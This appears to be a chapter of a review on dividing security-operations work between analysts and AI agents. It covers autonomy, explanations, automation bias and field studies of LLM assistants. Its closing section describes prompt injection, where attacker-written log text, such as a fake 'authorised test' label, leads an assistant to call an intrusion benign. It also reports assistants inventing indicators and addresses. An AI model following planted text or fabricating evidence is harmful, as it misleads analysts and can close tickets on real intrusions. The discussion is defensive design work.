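A survey can reach far more people than an exercise, but they have to imagine the agent. *Adapt and Overcome* surveyed 103 participants about how much autonomy an AI teammate should have during incident response. It used a factorial survey, in which researchers vary the details of short scenarios and work out statistically which details change people's answers. Each participant responded to ten scenarios, giving 1,030 judgements, though these carry less information than single judgements from 1,030 people would. The researchers then interviewed 22 of the participants about how an agent that adapts its autonomy would affect a team's performance and cohesion.

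The main finding is that a team can set the agent's autonomy by its work cycle, meaning the phase of work the team is in. What matters about a phase is how far the team follows formal processes during it and how predictable its tasks are. The natural reading is that an agent should have most freedom where the team has a written procedure and knows what is coming. Applied to the clerk's incident, it might work out like this:

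| Work | Written procedure? | Predictable? | Agent's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the clerk's recent sign-ins | Yes | Yes | Acts alone |
| Isolating a laptop after a password theft | Yes | Mostly | Acts, then reports |
| Working out whether the intruder had another way in | No | No | Suggests, and the analyst leads |
| Rebuilding the laptop from a standard image | Yes | Yes | Acts alone, and the analyst checks the result |

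This preference makes sense because a written procedure gives the analyst something to compare the agent's actions with, which makes mistakes easy to spot. A predictable task is also more likely to resemble the agent's training. When a task is unpredictable and has no written procedure, the analyst can't easily tell a clever action from a foolish one.

This rule does not account for the harm that waiting can cause. An unfamiliar attack in progress is unpredictable almost by definition, so the team would cut the agent's autonomy just when a delay of half a minute may matter most. One solution is to write more procedures in advance. If the team has already agreed what to do when an unknown device uses a finance account, containing the intruder becomes formal work, even though the intruder's next move is unknown.

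*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated SOC that arrived at a similar arrangement. At first, a person reviewed every alert flagged by its assistant, CyberAlly. As the assistant proved accurate, analysts moved to on-the-loop supervision of its routine classifications. It had partial or full autonomy to isolate computers and quarantine known threats under specific rules of engagement. So the agent had the most freedom in an urgent phase, but only for threats that the rules already covered.

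Analysts in that simulation checked everything at first and gradually came to treat CyberAlly as a reliable colleague. Their trust might be well founded, or it might come from no longer checking closely. A simulation with few errors can't show which.

None of the survey's 103 participants had to wait for the agent, overrule it or deal with its mistakes while answering. The survey can therefore show which arrangement people would find acceptable, but not that a team contains more attacks when it sets autonomy by phase. Acceptability still matters, because analysts may switch off an agent they dislike.

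### How explanations change decisions

Designers must also decide how much the agent should explain. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four styles of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant sorted 16 alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives, with recommendations from an AI. The participant always made the decision, so the study did not vary the AI's autonomy.

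Participants saw only the AI's confidence, as bars and shading, for four of the alerts. For another four, they read a reason of two or three sentences. Four more came with a counterfactual, which described what would have changed the recommendation (for instance, the alert would matter less if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats). Some of these also had sliders for trying out changes. The remaining four used a hybrid, which showed a confidence bar and kept the written reason behind a button. Rajhans rotated the order of the styles between participants so that practice would not favour one of them.

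| Style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Changed their mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Participants reported their own workload and trust. The hybrid's lead in accuracy over the counterfactual was not statistically significant, but both clearly beat the other two styles. For a designer, the most useful comparison is between the hybrid and the plain written reason. The hybrid took 2.4 seconds longer per alert, or 20 minutes over 500 alerts, but accuracy was 11 points higher. If that result carried over to a working SOC, the gain in accuracy would easily justify the extra time.

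It is doubtful that this result would carry over to real investigations. Participants spent about 20 seconds on an alert, whereas the analysts in Prophet Security's survey took over an hour on average to investigate one thoroughly. Participants also made only 96 decisions with each explanation style, of which about 79 were correct with the best style and 62 with the worst. The experiment had no group without an explanation and none without the AI. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was right, so we can't tell whether participants with the hybrid display judged better or simply followed good advice more often. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting guidelines preliminary.

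The results also don't show how explanation and autonomy interact. An analyst reading a recommendation has to decide whether to act, while an analyst reading about a laptop the agent has already isolated has to decide whether to reverse the isolation. The second analyst may need less explanation because the action is over, or more because nobody approved it. Testing this would require varying explanation and autonomy in the same experiment, but Rajhans varied only explanation.

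Tone matters as well as content. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 58 people without professional security experience work alone and with a language-model assistant. Thirty-four of them judged whether emails were phishing, with Llama 2 as the assistant. The other 24, who had computer science training, looked for intrusions in network records, with GPT-4 as the assistant. Both models are now several generations old.

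The assistant helped most with the harder task. Participants caught 59% of the intrusions alone and 75% with the assistant, although GPT-4 by itself caught only half. The people and the model must therefore have missed partly different intrusions. Practice may explain part of the gain, since every participant in this task worked alone first and then with the assistant.

In the phishing task, about half of the assistant's answers were definite ("this is a phishing email") and the rest were hedged. Tariq and colleagues report a regression coefficient of 1.57, which means that the odds of participants following the advice were nearly five times as high when the answer was definite. Definite wording had this effect even when the answer was wrong. A live screen that reports every action with the same certainty would therefore omit information that the analyst needs. Messages such as "Isolated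 the laptop: strong match with known password theft" and "Isolated the laptop: unusual traffic, cause unclear" would show the difference in certainty and take about the same time to read.

### Showing operators a forecast

An agent can also show the operator what it expects the attacker to do. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) tested this in a 40-round game with 80 software and IT workers recruited online. In each round, the player chose one of six connected points in a network to protect while an attacking program, trained by reinforcement learning, chose one to attack. Half the players saw a table of payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw forecasts on the links between points, calculated from a model of the attacker's behaviour, but neither group received a recommended move.

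The forecasts produced no statistically reliable gain in the share of data that players protected. In the last ten rounds, the group with forecasts scored 0.015 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, well within what chance would produce. The experiment could have missed a real benefit, because with 40 people per group it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least 0.63 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The scoring left little room for a difference. At most one of the six points could fall per round, so if all six had held the same amount of data, a player who guessed wrong every time would still have protected 83% of it. Players also chose which of the two games to join, so the groups may have differed from the start.

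In the game, the attacker moved mostly at random in the early rounds and used what it had learned mostly in the late ones. Automated defenders, which played separately against the same kind of attacker, did better than people in rounds 11 to 20 and slightly worse in the last 20. Aref and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive only, but a choice between people and automated defenders could depend on which rounds were examined. People also tended to protect the same point again after a success and to leave it after a failure. A patient attacker might learn to exploit this pattern, which the automated defenders didn't show.

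BAE found it hard to predict the exact target, which is one reason to keep forecasts modest on the live screen. This experiment suggests another, which is that a forecast takes up space and attention without reliably improving the choice.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator follows bad advice, for example by approving the isolation of a healthy payroll server because the agent proposed it. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the agent didn't flag it. For example, if the agent had never mentioned that the payroll server stopped sending data at 13:58, an analyst relying on it could have missed this.

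Errors of omission are probably the greater danger for someone on the loop, because watching an agent that is usually right gives them no particular moment to ask what is missing from the screen. Having to approve each action would at least give them a reason to look at it.

The safety report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correction took extra work, and also when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. If accepting an isolation takes one click and reversing it takes a form, a written justification and a second password, operators will accept the agent's decisions more often than they should. Extra steps may be sensible for dangerous reversals, but accepting the dangerous action should then take just as much work.

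*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier research, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance. This fits Rajhans's finding that novices sometimes accepted fluent written reasons uncritically. The paper also reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. By this standard, "The laptop contacted the payroll server for the first time" is a better explanation than "The behaviour matches an advanced intruder", because the analyst can check the first in the connection log, while checking the second would mean repeating the whole investigation.

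Another remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. The usual example is asking people to decide before they see the AI's decision, which also reduces over-reliance. This is impractical at machine speed, because the agent finishes before the analyst can form an opinion. It would suit slower work, such as the next morning's review, training, or deciding whether to isolate the payroll server when the team has twenty minutes.

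Evidence on how time pressure affects reliance on automation is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice for pathologists, cites one study in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and another in which they relied on it less. Perhaps some hurried people accept whatever is on the screen because they have less capacity to check it, while others ignore it and fall back on habit. Either would be bad for supervision, but they call for opposite corrections, so a SOC would have to measure which one its own analysts do.

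### Matching trust to the agent's record

Trust is calibrated when people rely on an agent about as much as its performance warrants. An analyst can trust an agent too little or too much, and a survey of how far analysts trust the system cannot detect either problem by itself. Rajhans labels the trust ratings "trust calibration", but a score of 77.9 is well calibrated only if the AI's performance warranted about that much trust.

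Tariq and colleagues counted how people responded to good and bad advice. In 42 cases across the two tasks, a participant had the wrong answer and the assistant had the right one. The participant switched to the right answer in 28 of them and kept the wrong one in 14. In another eight cases, a participant who had been right adopted the assistant's mistake. Participants therefore rejected helpful corrections more often than they accepted harmful ones. But the assistants gave outright wrong answers only about one time in ten, so there were few chances to be misled, and eight harmful switches is a worse result than the count alone suggests.

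Experience with an automated aid can also reduce people's trust in it. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* recounts experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people initially assumed that an unfamiliar aid was trustworthy. After working with it, they tended to stop using it, even when it outperformed them. When people received continuous feedback on how the aid's performance compared with their own, they no longer neglected an aid that outperformed them.

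A SOC could do the same for each type of action. Suppose reviewers have judged 100 laptop isolations and found 96 justified, but only 12 of 20 proposed server isolations. The overall figure of 90% (108 out of 120) would mislead the analyst in both cases, because it understates the agent's record on laptops and overstates it on servers. Each figure should appear next to the button for that action. The figures would need regular updating, since an agent that did well against last year's attackers may do badly against this year's. They also depend on reviewers who judge honestly and don't just endorse whatever the agent did.

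Analysts' preferences are some evidence of how well an interface works, but an organisation that chose one by asking analysts which they liked could easily choose a worse one. In the phishing task, 79% of participants rated working with the assistant as good or excellent and none reported low trust in it, yet only 60% of the emails that Llama 2 flagged when it worked alone were phishing. In Rajhans's experiment, people found written reasons fast and readable, but accuracy was better with counterfactuals, which they found the most tiring. Opinion and performance agreed more closely in Tariq and colleagues' intrusion task, where participants were more likely than those in the phishing task to say that the assistant had greatly improved their efficiency, and had in fact improved more.

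### The case against intervening during an attack

In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) acknowledges that an agent such as AICA may break the computer it is defending, for example by deleting important data, and that no design can fully remove this risk. Kott thinks that putting a person in charge who can step in is unlikely to produce good results, and doubts that better displays would make such live supervision work.

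Kott compares autonomous cyber defence to a self-driving car. When a pedestrian suddenly appears, the passenger could seize the wheel or leave the car to avoid the collision. The passenger has probably driven less since buying the car and is less alert and less capable than the system, so interfering would make matters worse. Kott argues that a person is even less likely to intervene successfully in cyber defence. Engineers designed cars for human drivers, but almost nothing about network traffic suits human senses, and its events are extremely numerous and brief.

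Before deployment, people should choose the agent's goals, decision rules and training examples, and test its behaviour. Once it is running, supervisors should observe it and, if they dislike what they see, change its goals, criteria or constraints, or give it more examples to learn from. They can do this without taking the agent offline, but they should avoid interrupting a fast sequence of decisions to change one of them.

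The setting explains much of this. Kott is considering an agent aboard a vehicle or an industrial robot, with no security specialist present and with malware that may have cut or faked the link to the monitoring centre. If people can't reach the agent, they can't stop it, however good the interface is. NATO's *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018) leaves more room for people, since its agents work under human control when ordered to and when conditions permit. Kott also accepts that outsiders must intervene if the malware defeats the agent, and wants a clear protocol for handing responsibility back and forth.

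Research on supervising automation supports the claim that people monitor it poorly. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a study of teams that combine people with several agents, cites many earlier studies in which monitoring more automated systems worsened situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), workload and target detection. In one simulation, an operator controlling four vehicles was overloaded for most of the mission even in a harmless setting, especially when communication was necessary. Operators may also neglect the agents when other work peaks, as it will during an attack. An analyst who presses "stop" after losing track of events might halt the one action that was containing the intruder.

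The weak point is the comparison with a car. A collision is over in a second and nobody can reverse it, so a passenger who reacts late cannot help. An agent also takes many containment actions in an instant, but their effects last until somebody undoes them, so the analyst can correct a mistake without thinking as fast as the agent. When the agent isolates the clerk's laptop at 14:01:03, the analyst cannot prevent it. If the analyst sees at 14:01:31 that it was a mistake and reconnects the laptop, the clerk has lost 28 seconds of work. The comparison does hold for an action such as wiping a disk, where the analyst can influence the outcome only before the agent acts.

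Whether live intervention can work depends less on how fast the agent decides than on how long the harm takes to build up and whether anyone can reverse it. An earlier NATO workshop had sorted agents' actions along partly similar lines, using a scheme borrowed from work on aircraft cockpits (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*). The lowest level consists of reflexes, which the agent carries out alone, perhaps without reporting them, and which the operator can't override. The next level consists of prepared routines. The agent waits for an order to run one or, if it can't receive orders, follows a default that the operator already knows and may override when communications allow. Some decisions need information from elsewhere, so the agent must wait for it. Finally, the agent may hand a task it cannot do to another agent or a person.

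The payroll question on the live screen resembles a prepared routine with a default, since the server stays connected unless the analyst answers by 14:03. Disabling the clerk's account was close to a reflex, except that the analyst could reverse it. The workshop sorted actions mainly by how much communication a military unit could risk. A SOC with reliable links could use the same scheme but sort actions by reversibility instead. It would probably want very few actions that nobody can override.

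Kott's alternative also has drawbacks. Adjusting the agent after an incident does not help the systems it has already harmed. If one bad rule makes the agent disable a different clerk's account every minute, more clerks lose their accounts while the supervisor waits for a calm moment to change the rule. Pausing the agent would be a crude live intervention, but much easier than trying to improve on a particular decision. Giving the agent further examples works only if it can learn in service, which BAE assumed many defensive agents could not. A supervisor who reviews the agent's record the next day can also suffer from automation bias. They have more time and can decide before seeing the agent's reasons, but they still have to notice what the agent left out of the record.

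None of the experiments with people tests Kott's claim directly. The NATO prototype advised its users, and the assistants that Rajhans and Tariq's team used left every decision to the participant. Aref and colleagues' players defended the network themselves. A proper test would give operators an agent that acts alone and sometimes makes planted mistakes. Some operators could pause it or undo its actions during an attack, while others could only change its rules between attacks. The test would have to count the good actions that operators wrongly stopped as well as the bad ones they caught, because counting only the catches would favour intervention. It would also need far more than six teams. Even 40 operators in each group, as in Aref and colleagues' game, would reliably reveal only a fairly large difference, and working analysts are harder to recruit than online participants.

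## AI assistants in working security operations centres

The participants in those experiments worked on prepared cases, and their mistakes did not affect a real network. An analyst in a working SOC has to file a report on every ticket (the record of an alert and the team's response) and may have to defend that report later. Several research teams have studied language-model assistants under these conditions. The assistants look things up and draft text but leave containment to people, so the studies offer little evidence about supervising an agent that acts alone. They offer more evidence about what makes an analyst rely on a machine's account of an incident and how much of that account the analyst checks.

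### An assistant built by working analysts

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months inside the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students joined as first-line analysts, went through the usual training and worked regular shifts. Their colleagues at any one time were 10 to 20 other students, two full-time analysts and two managers.

The researchers found that analysts spent little of their shifts on judgement. To close a typical alert, an analyst copied an address from one browser tab, pasted it into another, waited for the result, and repeated this across several unconnected systems. The researchers therefore built an agent, the Companion, to collect the evidence and draft the report, leaving the decision to the analyst.

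Given a ticket number, the Companion retrieves the alert and then consults up to four kinds of source. Reputation services, which collect reports of malicious addresses and files, show whether anyone has flagged the outside address in the alert. The SIEM, a system that gathers logs from across an organisation, shows which internal address contacted that outside address. Because internal addresses move between devices, the Companion checks which device held the internal address at the time, then looks up that device's owner. Each lookup depends on the previous result, so the language model selects the next one after each result and stops when it has enough information to write the report.

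The model can call only a fixed set of read-only functions. It cannot isolate a computer, disable an account or close a ticket. It runs on a machine inside the SOC, so names and internal addresses stay on the university's network. For most of the deployment, the team used GLM-4.7-Flash, which is small enough to share that machine with the rest of the system.

While the Companion works, its web page displays each reasoning step, query and raw result, and the system keeps them afterwards. The analyst can ask follow-up questions, supply missing context, or start again with different instructions. The analyst then files a closing report in the ticketing system, as before, using as much of the draft as seems right.

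In *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran ten real tickets through an earlier prototype of a similar agent. It found relevant intelligence for eight tickets but produced invented or irrelevant indicators for the other two. It sometimes passed made-up addresses, domain names or file fingerprints to the lookup tools, then wrote incorrect reports from the results. Logging each tool call let the team trace these mistakes, which is why every query is worth keeping.

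### Why analysts wanted screenshots

The Companion's first version presented its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. In more than four weeks, they closed only three tickets with its help. The researchers then changed the tools so that each lookup also opened the corresponding web page and saved a screenshot. Over the last four weeks of records, analysts used the Companion on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets. In the study that followed the change, they kept at least some of its screenshots in the closing report for 95 of the 105 tickets.

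Banstola and colleagues attribute the change to verifiability, meaning that an analyst can confirm a result without redoing the work. The model may make up the text it writes, but it cannot produce images, so a screenshot must have come from the tool. The figures also fit another explanation, that the new version saved analysts work as well as reassuring them. Analysts in this SOC always attached screenshots to their own reports, and reviewers expected them, so users of the first version still had to visit each page. Both explanations support supplying the evidence that analysts already use, in the form in which they use it.

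A screenshot shows what a service returned, but the assistant may have looked up the wrong thing. In one ticket, a university computer had contacted a harmless service that tells users their own internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses the same service, so the alert included a link to a sample of that malware as background. The Companion wrongly treated the sample as something found on the computer, looked up its fingerprint, and reported an infection. Because the lookup itself was genuine, a display has to show where the fingerprint came from, as well as the result, to expose such a mistake.

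### What analysts kept and what they deleted

The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the closing reports on 108 tickets, up to the end of July 2026. Six analysts contributed, but three of them handled 100 of the tickets. Analysts reused the draft's text, in whole or in part, on 91% of tickets. They accepted its judgement less often:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst reached the same verdict | Analyst deleted the recommended action |
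|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |

Most of the disagreement was over uncertain cases, 26 of which analysts closed as benign. Fifteen of those were the same alert, for a type of web address that lets outsiders reach a computer inside the network. Attackers use such addresses, but so do students at this university for their own projects. The analysts knew this from experience, but it wasn't in any source available to the Companion.

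The 38 benign verdicts are more worrying, because analysts agreed with every one. Nobody investigated the alerts independently, and an analyst who has just read a persuasive case for "benign" is hardly an independent check. All 38 alerts may have been harmless, as most alerts are, but a missed intrusion would also appear in this data as agreement. Even if somebody had confirmed all 38, the sample would be too small to rule out a miss rate of up to about 8% (at 95% confidence).

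Banstola and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the mistakes that analysts caught. In one ticket, the Companion cited a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any result, and the analyst discovered this by asking where it came from. On 12 tickets, analysts filled in details that the tools had failed to retrieve, and on five they removed fragments of the Companion's instructions from the draft. Analysts clearly read some drafts with care. On 91 of the 108 tickets, though, they sent no message after the opening request, and towards the end one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The published data does not show how closely analysts examined the evidence on those 91 tickets.

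On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the Companion's statements of uncertainty before closing the alert as benign. The analyst may have been right every time, but later readers of the closing report will not learn that the Companion's draft included these statements, or why the analyst dismissed them. The original draft remains in the Companion's logs, which only the research team can read.

Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's instructions, including the order of its lookups and when to abandon a line of enquiry. Drafts written under an analyst's own instructions had a median similarity of 98.2% to the closing report, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. This is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because the score measures shared wording. A report an analyst writes from scratch already scores about 50% because it concerns the same incident, and a draft in the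 analyst's preferred layout will score higher even if the investigation behind it is no better. Personal instructions may also make the assistant miss unfamiliar explanations, for example if they tell it to stop at the first familiar one.

### The cost of checking

An assistant saves time only if checking its work is quicker than doing the work. Suppose a ticket takes m minutes by hand, a draft takes c minutes to check, and the analyst discards a share r of the drafts and does those tickets by hand. The average ticket then takes c + rm minutes, so the assistant saves time when c is less than (1 − r)m. This leaves out the wait for the draft, when the analyst can do other work.

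At the university, analysts wrote about one report in ten from scratch. If a ticket takes 15 minutes by hand, writing those reports adds an average of 1.5 minutes per ticket, so the assistant saves time only if checking its work takes less than 13.5 minutes. An analyst who repeats every lookup might need nearly that long, which would help explain why the text-only version was used so little. If screenshots cut checking to four minutes, the average ticket would take 5.5 minutes, saving the analyst 9.5 minutes.

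How much time the Companion saves is hard to establish. Banstola and colleagues estimate a saving of 30 to 50% for the three heaviest users. One closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, having earlier estimated 10 to 20 minutes for manual work. Another had a median of 7.6 minutes, against an earlier estimate of about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, within that analyst's estimate for complex tickets but well above the 8 minutes quoted for routine ones. The measured times include interruptions, so they overstate the time spent working, but the manual times are guesses, and analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion.

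An analyst can also reduce c to zero by not checking, and a SOC manager who looked only at closing times would mistake this for an improvement.

Starting the Companion before an analyst opens the ticket might save more time. It currently starts when an analyst gives it a ticket, but the average alert in Prophet Security's survey waited 55 minutes for attention. Because the Companion's tools are read-only, a SOC with enough computing power could run it on every alert immediately and have a draft ready when the analyst opens the ticket. The analyst could then start on the decision without first spending another 75 minutes investigating. This would still be about half an hour after the average intruder has moved to a second computer, which is too late for the fast attacks, but the draft could also help to order the queue so that the most serious alerts wait least.

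### A company SOC and three smaller tools

In *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) used the same method in a multinational company, where two doctoral students worked remotely with the security team for six months. The students built three tools with the analysts. One writes search queries for the SIEM, another drafts root cause analyses of incidents, and the third finds computers that have stopped reporting to the security vendor's platform. Analysts could not put alerts into ChatGPT, so the tools ran on a small model inside the company. The two field studies share some senior authors, so they are not fully independent.

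The query tool did badly at first. Its examples came almost entirely from the vendor's website, and it could not read the alert under investigation, so it filled its queries with generic or invented values. The students added a box for log data, and analysts, on their superiors' instructions, contributed examples from their own work. Use of the tool then increased. The tool for finding silent computers needed permission to fetch data from internal systems by itself, which the company's AI governance team had not given by the end of the study. Analysts therefore had to supply the data by hand, which removed much of the benefit.

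Errors in an assistant's queries can be harder to catch than errors in its text. If a query fails to run, the analyst sees an error message. If it runs but searches the wrong log, it returns nothing, which looks the same as finding no threat. An analyst at the university caught a mistake of this kind because a screenshot of an empty result showed that the Companion had searched only one security log. The display should therefore show every empty result with the query that produced it and the period and logs it covered.

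The root-cause tool has stricter instructions. It must reuse details from the incident record, give evidence for each contributing factor, and mark details missing from the data as not available. Hahn and colleagues studied usefulness and adoption rather than accuracy, so it is unclear how reliably the model follows these instructions. The analysts treated its output as provisional. They asked whether they could inspect a result quickly, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether checking took more effort than the tool saved. One new recruit reported starting investigations with the root-cause tool to find an approach. That may be a good way to learn, but new recruits are also the least likely to recognise a bad approach.

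### What practitioners will not delegate

Both field studies concern tools that researchers built with their users. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) has a wider scope, drawing on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They included analysts, engineers, managers and red-teamers, who attack an organisation's systems to test them. All had used language models, and most worked in Europe.

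The interviewees valued language models for writing reports and summarising news about threats. A majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Some wanted detection to produce the same result every time. One red-teamer said, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms." Others complained that the models lacked information about the local network. One SOC manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because both involve large encrypted transfers at night.

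The complaint about local knowledge applies less to an assistant that can look things up. Many of the interviewees were describing general chatbots, and models improved greatly during and after the interviews. Access to the backup schedule would probably have solved the manager's problem. But the students' projects at the university show that some of the knowledge an assistant needs exists only in analysts' heads, and somebody has to write it down before a model can use it.

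Analysts use chatbots in ways that are broadly in line with these views. Singh and colleagues collected 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one organisation put to GPT-4 over ten months. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that 31% of the queries were about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% were about writing or editing text. These analysts were mostly asking for help with part of the work and making the decisions themselves.

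One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that waiting to act was riskier than acting wrongly, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees was already using a language model on "impossible traveller" alerts, in which one account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Mistakes are easy to reverse in both examples, which probably explains their confidence better than any difference of opinion about the models.

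The interviewees worried most about over-reliance. One manager said that if the model works well, people might skip a review, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody chose to give it. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check its output. Analysts have difficulty noticing this automation bias in themselves. A SOC could measure it by giving a random one in twenty of its "benign" tickets to a second analyst who has not seen the draft, and counting how often that analyst disagrees with the original verdict.

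Most interviewees wanted language models to err towards raising the alarm because they feared missed attacks more than false alarms. But analysts at the university deleted the recommended action from 34 of 108 drafts, and someone who deletes unnecessary recommendations every day may eventually delete a necessary one out of habit. Stating the specific reason for each warning would help analysts distinguish unusual doubts from routine ones.

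### Explanations that raise trust, and summaries that leave things out

Many interviewees wanted the model to give its reasoning and sources. Others said that a model's citations are not always reliable, and that it can argue convincingly for a wrong conclusion. An earlier deployment supports these doubts. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2021) gave working analysts tools that explained an AI's assessment of suspicious events. The tools increased trust, but the analysts did not use them much, and their decisions were no more accurate.

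Nyre-Yu and colleagues, then at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, concluded that designers must consider who the users are, how they work and how inclined they are to trust such output. The screenshots at the university show the difference this can make. Explanation tools typically describe how a model reached its answer, but an analyst closing a ticket mainly needs to know what happened on the network.

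AI-written reports need checking, even though report writing is the task practitioners are most willing to hand over. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) worked with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that the AI wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts wrote with the AI's help, they could produce more readable and consistent summaries with less effort. Hahn and colleagues point out that this was a controlled experiment on summaries written after the event. A summary written during an attack, while new evidence is still arriving, is probably harder to get right.

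Omissions are harder to catch than errors. An analyst could check every sentence of a summary against the logs and still not notice that it leaves out a second stolen account. Linking sentences to evidence doesn't solve this, because an omission has no sentence to link from. The display could also list the evidence that no sentence uses, for example "4 of 31 records do not appear in this summary", with a line describing each. An analyst could then find the omission in a few seconds by spotting an unfamiliar account name in the list.

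### One alert in two displays

The alert that analysts at the university kept closing as benign is a good test because they were probably right nearly every time. Banstola and colleagues published one example with identifying details removed. At 14:01:15 on 6 July 2026, an internal computer contacted a four-word web address belonging to Cloudflare's tunnel service, which makes a computer inside a network reachable from outside.

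Suppose that this computer belongs to the payroll office. Suppose also that the assistant tried to find out which program had made the connection, but the search failed. A poor display might then read:

*This activity is likely benign. Cloudflare tunnels are common on university networks, and no reputation service has flagged this address. No suspicious programs were identified. Confidence: 87%. Recommendation: close the ticket.*

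Each sentence is more or less true, but together they mislead. "No suspicious programs were identified" doesn't reveal that the search failed. The reputation check means little, because a newly created address has no history. The paragraph omits the payroll office, the one fact that separates this alert from the harmless ones. The 87% has no stated basis and suggests no next step. The analyst would have to repeat the lookups to discover any of this, and is unlikely to bother after seeing ten such alerts this month.

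A better display begins with the verdict and the next step: "Uncertain. A payroll computer opened a tunnel, and we don't know which program did it. Ask the payroll office whether anyone set it up." The evidence follows:

| Finding | Where to check it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A computer contacted a tunnel address at 14:01:15 | Connection record in the SIEM | Strong |
| The computer belongs to the payroll office | Record of who held the address at 14:01, and the device register | Strong, if the register is up to date |
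| No reputation service has flagged the address | Screenshot of the result | Weak: new addresses have no history |
| Analysts closed the last ten such alerts as benign | The ten tickets | Weak: all ten involved students' computers |
| The program responsible is unknown | The query and its error message | Search failed |

Each entry in the middle column opens the exact record, so the analyst can check the payroll connection with two clicks instead of three logins. The table attaches uncertainty to particular findings, so the analyst can see what would resolve it. A single percentage would not distinguish a failed search from weak evidence. The table takes longer to read than the paragraph, perhaps a minute instead of fifteen seconds, but the extra time is worthwhile for an alert that could mean an intruder in the payroll system. For the ten student alerts, a one-line version would be enough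 if it included the computer's owner.

The display should appear inside the ticket. Analysts in the company study did not want their new tools scattered across several platforms. They accepted the Companion even though it ran on a separate web page, because its reports matched what they would have written themselves, so a report's format may matter more than where it appears. But with a separate page, the analyst has to copy the report into the ticket by hand and can leave out any doubts it contains. Inside the ticket, the "search failed" line could stay in the closing report until the analyst repeats the search or writes down why the failure does not matter.

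### Text that the attacker wrote

Links to the evidence help only if the evidence is trustworthy, and much of what an assistant reads in a SOC comes from the attacker. Attackers write phishing emails, name files, choose web addresses, and control some of the details that a program sends when it connects to a server, all of which can end up in a log. A language model receives its instructions and the material it analyses as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model may follow as an instruction or accept as a fact, such as a claim that the activity is part of an approved test.

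Thurner and colleagues did not include prompt injection in the list of risks they presented to interviewees, but the interviewees repeatedly raised it. One analyst warned that no reliable defence exists yet. A red-teamer added that a model on the organisation's own machines is still a target. The local hosting in both field studies therefore protects confidential data but does not prevent prompt injection.

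Read-only tools limit the damage an assistant can do but do not prevent it entirely. Banstola and colleagues argue that a Companion run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the SOC's systems. However, if planted text leads to a "benign" draft and the analyst files it, the SOC has closed the ticket on a real intrusion. An assistant that can search the web can also leak information without changing anything, because the search terms leave the network.

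When an AI assistant's summary relies on text that an attacker could have written, the analyst should treat it as partly the attacker's account. A screenshot does not protect against this, because it reproduces the attacker's words. It is safer for ordinary software to copy times, addresses and device owners from the logs into the display, so that the model cannot alter them. The display can show any outside text as a quotation, with its source. Before an analyst accepts a "benign" verdict, the system could repeat the assessment with the outside text removed. If the verdict changes, the original verdict depended on text the attacker may have written, and a person should investigate from the beginning.

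In the payroll case, the connection might carry a label calling it an authorised test of the pay system. A model writing the poor display could easily turn this into "The activity is consistent with authorised testing", and the analyst could not tell that the claim came from the other end of the tunnel. In the better display, the label appears in quotation marks as "text sent by the unknown program", next to a note that the university's own records contain no such test. The analyst then rings the payroll office, using the number in the staff directory.

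## Dividing a security centre's tasks between people and agents

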